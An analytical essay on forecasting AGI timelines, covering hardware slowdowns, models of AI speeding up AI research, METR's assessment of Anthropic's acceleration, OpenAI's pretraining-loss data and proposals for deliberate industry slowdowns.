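6. Decide how likely the slowdown is, and average the chances of AGI by each date. Don't average the medians, because that hides the tail.

For example, a forecaster at the end of 2026 might think AGI is equally likely to need 4, 7, 10, 15 or 25 more doublings of four months each, and see a 60% chance that growth will halve at the end of 2028. The last two columns of the table of doublings show the waits. The chance of AGI by the end of 2029 stays at 40%, since AI would complete seven doublings by then with or without the slowdown. The chance by the end of 2031 falls from 80% to 68%, and by the end of 2036 from 100% to 88%. The forecaster's advice to someone planning for the next three years shouldn't change, but a funder choosing between projects that would produce results in 2029 and in 2036 has slightly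 more reason to support the later ones.

The first step prevents the most serious mistake, which is counting the same slowdown twice. Suppose growth in computing power halves at the end of 2028. If none of the forecasts allowed for that, the rule would leave Kokotajlo's August median for the Automated Coder at November 2027, move Lifland's from January 2030 to January 2031, and move the LEAP experts' median for AGI from 2050 to the early 2070s. But people who expect AGI in 2050 are hardly extending the trends of 2026. Many of them probably chose so late a date because they already expect progress to slow, so adding two more decades would count the slowdown again.

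## Whether AI that speeds up AI research could offset slower hardware

AI companies now use their own models to plan experiments, write the code for them and analyse the results. If this speeds up research, it leads to better models, which can then help more. This feedback loop could keep AI improving quickly even while growth in computing power slows, depending on what limits algorithmic progress. AI can take over more and more of human researchers' work, but it can't supply the chips needed to test which ideas work.

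### Labour and chips in AI research

The Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model leaves out the loop, because in it only compute for experiments improves algorithms. An appendix to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* adds research labour, *L*:

rate of change of *A* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × (*L*^*α* × *E*^(1−*α*))^*λ*

As before, *A* is the efficiency of algorithms, *E* is experimental compute, *β* is how much harder ideas become to find and *λ* is how much extra research effort helps. The new number, *α*, is the weight on labour. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.55, a value from a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If *λ* is 1 and AI makes labour ten times as productive, algorithms improve 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5 times as fast on the same chips.

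This equation lets labour make up for any shortage of chips, which is doubtful. A thousand brilliant researchers who share one chip would spend most of their time waiting for it. Economists allow for this with a more general formula, in which *σ* measures how easily one input replaces the other:

research speed = (0.55 × *L*^*r* + 0.45 × *E*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/*σ*

*L* and *E* both equal 1 before AI starts to help. When *σ* is 1, the formula reduces to the simpler one, and when *σ* is 0, research goes only as fast as the scarcer input allows. The table shows the speed of research if labour grows and experimental compute stays the same.

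| Ease of substitution (*σ*) | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 13 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first three rows give similar results when labour doubles but vastly different ones when it becomes abundant, so early experience with AI assistants is little evidence of which row is right.

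The same formula gives the labour needed to offset slower hardware. Suppose training compute has been growing 5-fold a year and algorithms have been improving 3.5-fold. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, to 2.2-fold, algorithms have to improve 7.8-fold a year to compensate, about 1.6 times as fast as before on the same scale. At first, that takes 2.5 times as much labour if *σ* is 1 and 3.5 times as much if *σ* is 0.5. If *σ* is 0.25, no amount of labour is enough. If compute stops growing, algorithms have to improve 2.3 times as fast, which takes 4.5 times as much labour if *σ* is 1 and is already impossible if *σ* is 0.5.

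Those amounts of labour would not be enough for long, because ideas get harder to find. The loop can keep going on a fixed stock of chips only if better algorithms add labour fast enough to make up for this. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If that is the only gain, and *σ* is 1, progress speeds up when *λ*/*β* is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8, and fades when it is below. The estimate for OpenAI was about 0.95, so the loop would fade. But better algorithms also make each AI researcher more capable. If a doubling of efficiency made AI labour four times as useful, the threshold would fall to about 0.91, and the loop would just sustain itself. The estimate of 0.95 is far too rough to show which case applies, especially since it comes from a model without labour. If *σ* is well below 1, the loop fades in either case.

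Some evidence counts against the strictest kind of bottleneck. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, according to METR's *Notes*. Thomas Kwa of METR infers that coding agents alone make its researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree. One participant in a discussion of Kwa's estimate calculated that researchers who had spent half their time on other work could at most have doubled their output of useful code if that other work were a strict bottleneck. But much of the extra code may be of little use, and this evidence is about researchers' time rather than chips.

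### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on this feedback loop comes from METR, which sent staff into Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

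METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 times or three times the earlier one, and not everyone on its team agreed.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later rise,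 or because other companies tune their models more to benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the most important of these. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration in AI's abilities coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, both mostly the work of people.

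Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold details that could help competitors go faster. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose where a redaction mattered. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions make the work harder to check, but wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

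METR deserves some trust on this because it had been hard to convince. In May, METR (2026) rejected an Anthropic staff survey as evidence about AI's contribution, citing its small sample and question framing. In this autumn's informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

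Anthropic's own estimate was also close to METR's. In the public version of its August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

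### Whether the speed-up came from labour or from chips

To double the pace of progress, an AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the hidden evidence.

If algorithms and training compute normally contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for two to three times. She gives labour and experimental compute equal weight, so labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. She then raises her guess to about ten, because several months of faster research have already used up some of the easier ideas. Her figure is close to the 12 in the staff polls, although neither is a measurement.

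If *σ* were 0.5 and experimental compute had only followed its old trend, even unlimited labour could have made algorithms improve at most 2.2 times as fast. A doubling in the overall pace of progress would therefore suggest that AI labour replaces chips fairly well. An overall speed-up of 1.3 times, at the low end of METR's range, would not, because it would need algorithms to improve only 1.6 times as fast, which is possible with a *σ* of 0.5.

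Karthik Tadepalli has a different explanation. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, they have *K* times as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong reason to give them *K* times as much compute for experiments. Research then speeds up by

*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that increase and compute for 45%. Applying this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI gives 44% for AI's labour and 36% for the additional chips. Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in research compute.

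His argument relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and the public doesn't know how much its experimental compute grew. The cost of additional chips may also have risen so steeply that Anthropic bought fewer than he assumes. If AI was the reason for buying the chips, it could still be credited with the whole speed-up, but that doesn't help if hardware slows. If labour and experimental compute both tripled, research would go three times as fast at any value of *σ*, including zero. METR's doubling would then be no evidence that the loop can work without more chips.

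The interviews suggest that chips matter. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Each experiment uses compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Even if the finding is correct, it covers only one year, and a company whose compute has been quadrupling annually could easily go that long without a shortage. The slowdown in compute growth that worries forecasters would start around 2028.

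### Whether AI can choose good experiments

AI will need more experiments if it is bad at choosing them. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

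With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the test is too small to rank the models or show that they are getting worse. It does suggest that the best models are still clearly behind people. The results come from proposals for safety research, where it can take years to learn whether an idea was good. Much of the work of making models more capable gives quicker feedback, and AI may choose better there.

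The loop depends more on hardware when the AI has poor judgement. If one in five of a good researcher's ideas works and one in ten of an AI's, the AI has to run twice as many experiments for each success. This matters little while chips are plentiful. In a hardware slowdown, a company would have to take chips for the extra experiments from training runs or paying customers, and the AIs doing the research also need chips to run on.

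### From METR's estimate to a forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project started from METR's figures when it forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues take the figures to mean that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Attributing 80% of the increase in Anthropic's index to AI gives about the same result, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. They calculate that this speedup puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

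| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
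| Tom Davidson's simple model of a self-sustaining loop | During 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use data from the same company. They also assume that no bottleneck will appear in the next year or so. Davidson's model gives its date only if the loop can sustain itself on software alone, which is the main point in dispute. But several of the extrapolations ignore any further speed-up from automation, so their dates will be too late if the loop gets stronger.

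The forecasters got the February date by generating thousands of possible histories with the full model and discarding those that didn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up. But three months earlier, even the version with Kokotajlo's assumptions had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, so the surviving runs are unusual. In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the *TASTE* results. When the forecasters also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later.

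Filtering treats the 1.7 as a known fact, although METR's estimate is very uncertain. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting a doubling if the real speed-up from AI was at least 1.7, and a 10% chance if it was smaller. Someone who fully trusted the August model's 4% should then have raised it only to

(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

Lifland and colleagues no longer trust the August model that much. They think it was wrong and have looked for the reason, but they have no firm answer yet. This justifies giving METR's result more weight, but it is also a reason to doubt the dates from a filtered version of the same model.

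Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change, though he thinks some people are overreacting. In his response to the new forecasts, he complains that many people are only now adjusting to news they should have taken into account months ago, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration all along. He also warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates produce very different dates. If AGI needs ten more years of progress at the old pace, it is 7.7 years away at 1.3 times that pace, five years away at twice the pace and 3.3 years away at three times. If the pace is now double and doubles again every year, AGI is a little over two years away. All of these cases are compatible with METR's report. He advises people to plan both for superintelligence in 2027 and for the possibility that it doesn't arrive that year.

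A slowdown in hardware would come too late to make much difference in the fastest case, but in the slower cases its effect would depend on how well AI labour can replace chips.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

On 22 November, OpenAI released data that suggest faster progress at a second company. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that come next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should track this loss because most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining.

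OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on part of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls more in nine months than it did in the previous four years. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before, so the decline should have been slowing.

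The sevenfold figure is high largely because earlier progress was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If loss had been falling by 0.05 a year, the new rate would be only three times as fast. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user blames the slow period on OpenAI's repeated failure to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's president had described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas accumulated in the meantime, and quickly trained larger models on chips it already had. The rapid progress would end once it had caught up.

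This explanation fits the timing well, and the loss data don't show that AI did the research. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Partway through the series, the company changed how its models split text into pieces, and it has acknowledged that the set of code was small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of what AI can do. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capabilities index and GPT-4o scored 127, mostly because of reinforcement learning. The reverse seems to have happened this year, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend but broader capability indices did not. METR has tentatively suggested that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers (Techkoll,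 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The break in loss therefore does not show that AI in general is improving seven times as fast as before. For forecasters, the record mainly suggests that algorithms and training methods can still improve abruptly, so any fixed rate of algorithmic progress they assume could prove too high or too low.

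### If companies or governments slow AI on purpose

OpenAI published its losses partly to help companies agree on limits. Pachocki proposed that each developer should stop at an agreed level of loss until it could better understand and monitor its models. In September, during METR's visit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's chief science officer answered the proposal on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but thinks a limit based on loss has drawbacks, since loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Companies under such a limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, or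 use the time to find better training methods, so the delay to AGI might be much shorter than the pause.

A deliberate slowdown would make the forecasts harder to judge. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial slowdown, while many other forecasts don't specify whether they assume this. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall forecast is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. If governments impose a pause in 2028 and 2030 ends without AGI, the 48% forecast counts as a slight miss, but the 60% forecast can't be judged because it applied only if there was no slowdown.

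Such a pause would lend little support to a sceptic who had predicted AGI in 2045 because they expected chips to improve slowly or thought benchmarks were misleading. Someone who had predicted the pause itself would deserve credit. But forecasters could also use a slowdown as an excuse, particularly if companies stopped releasing models but kept improving them internally. The fairest test would compare predictions with progress up to the date the slowdown began, including progress in unreleased models. Outsiders can see that progress only if companies keep publishing data like OpenAI's and giving access to evaluators like METR.
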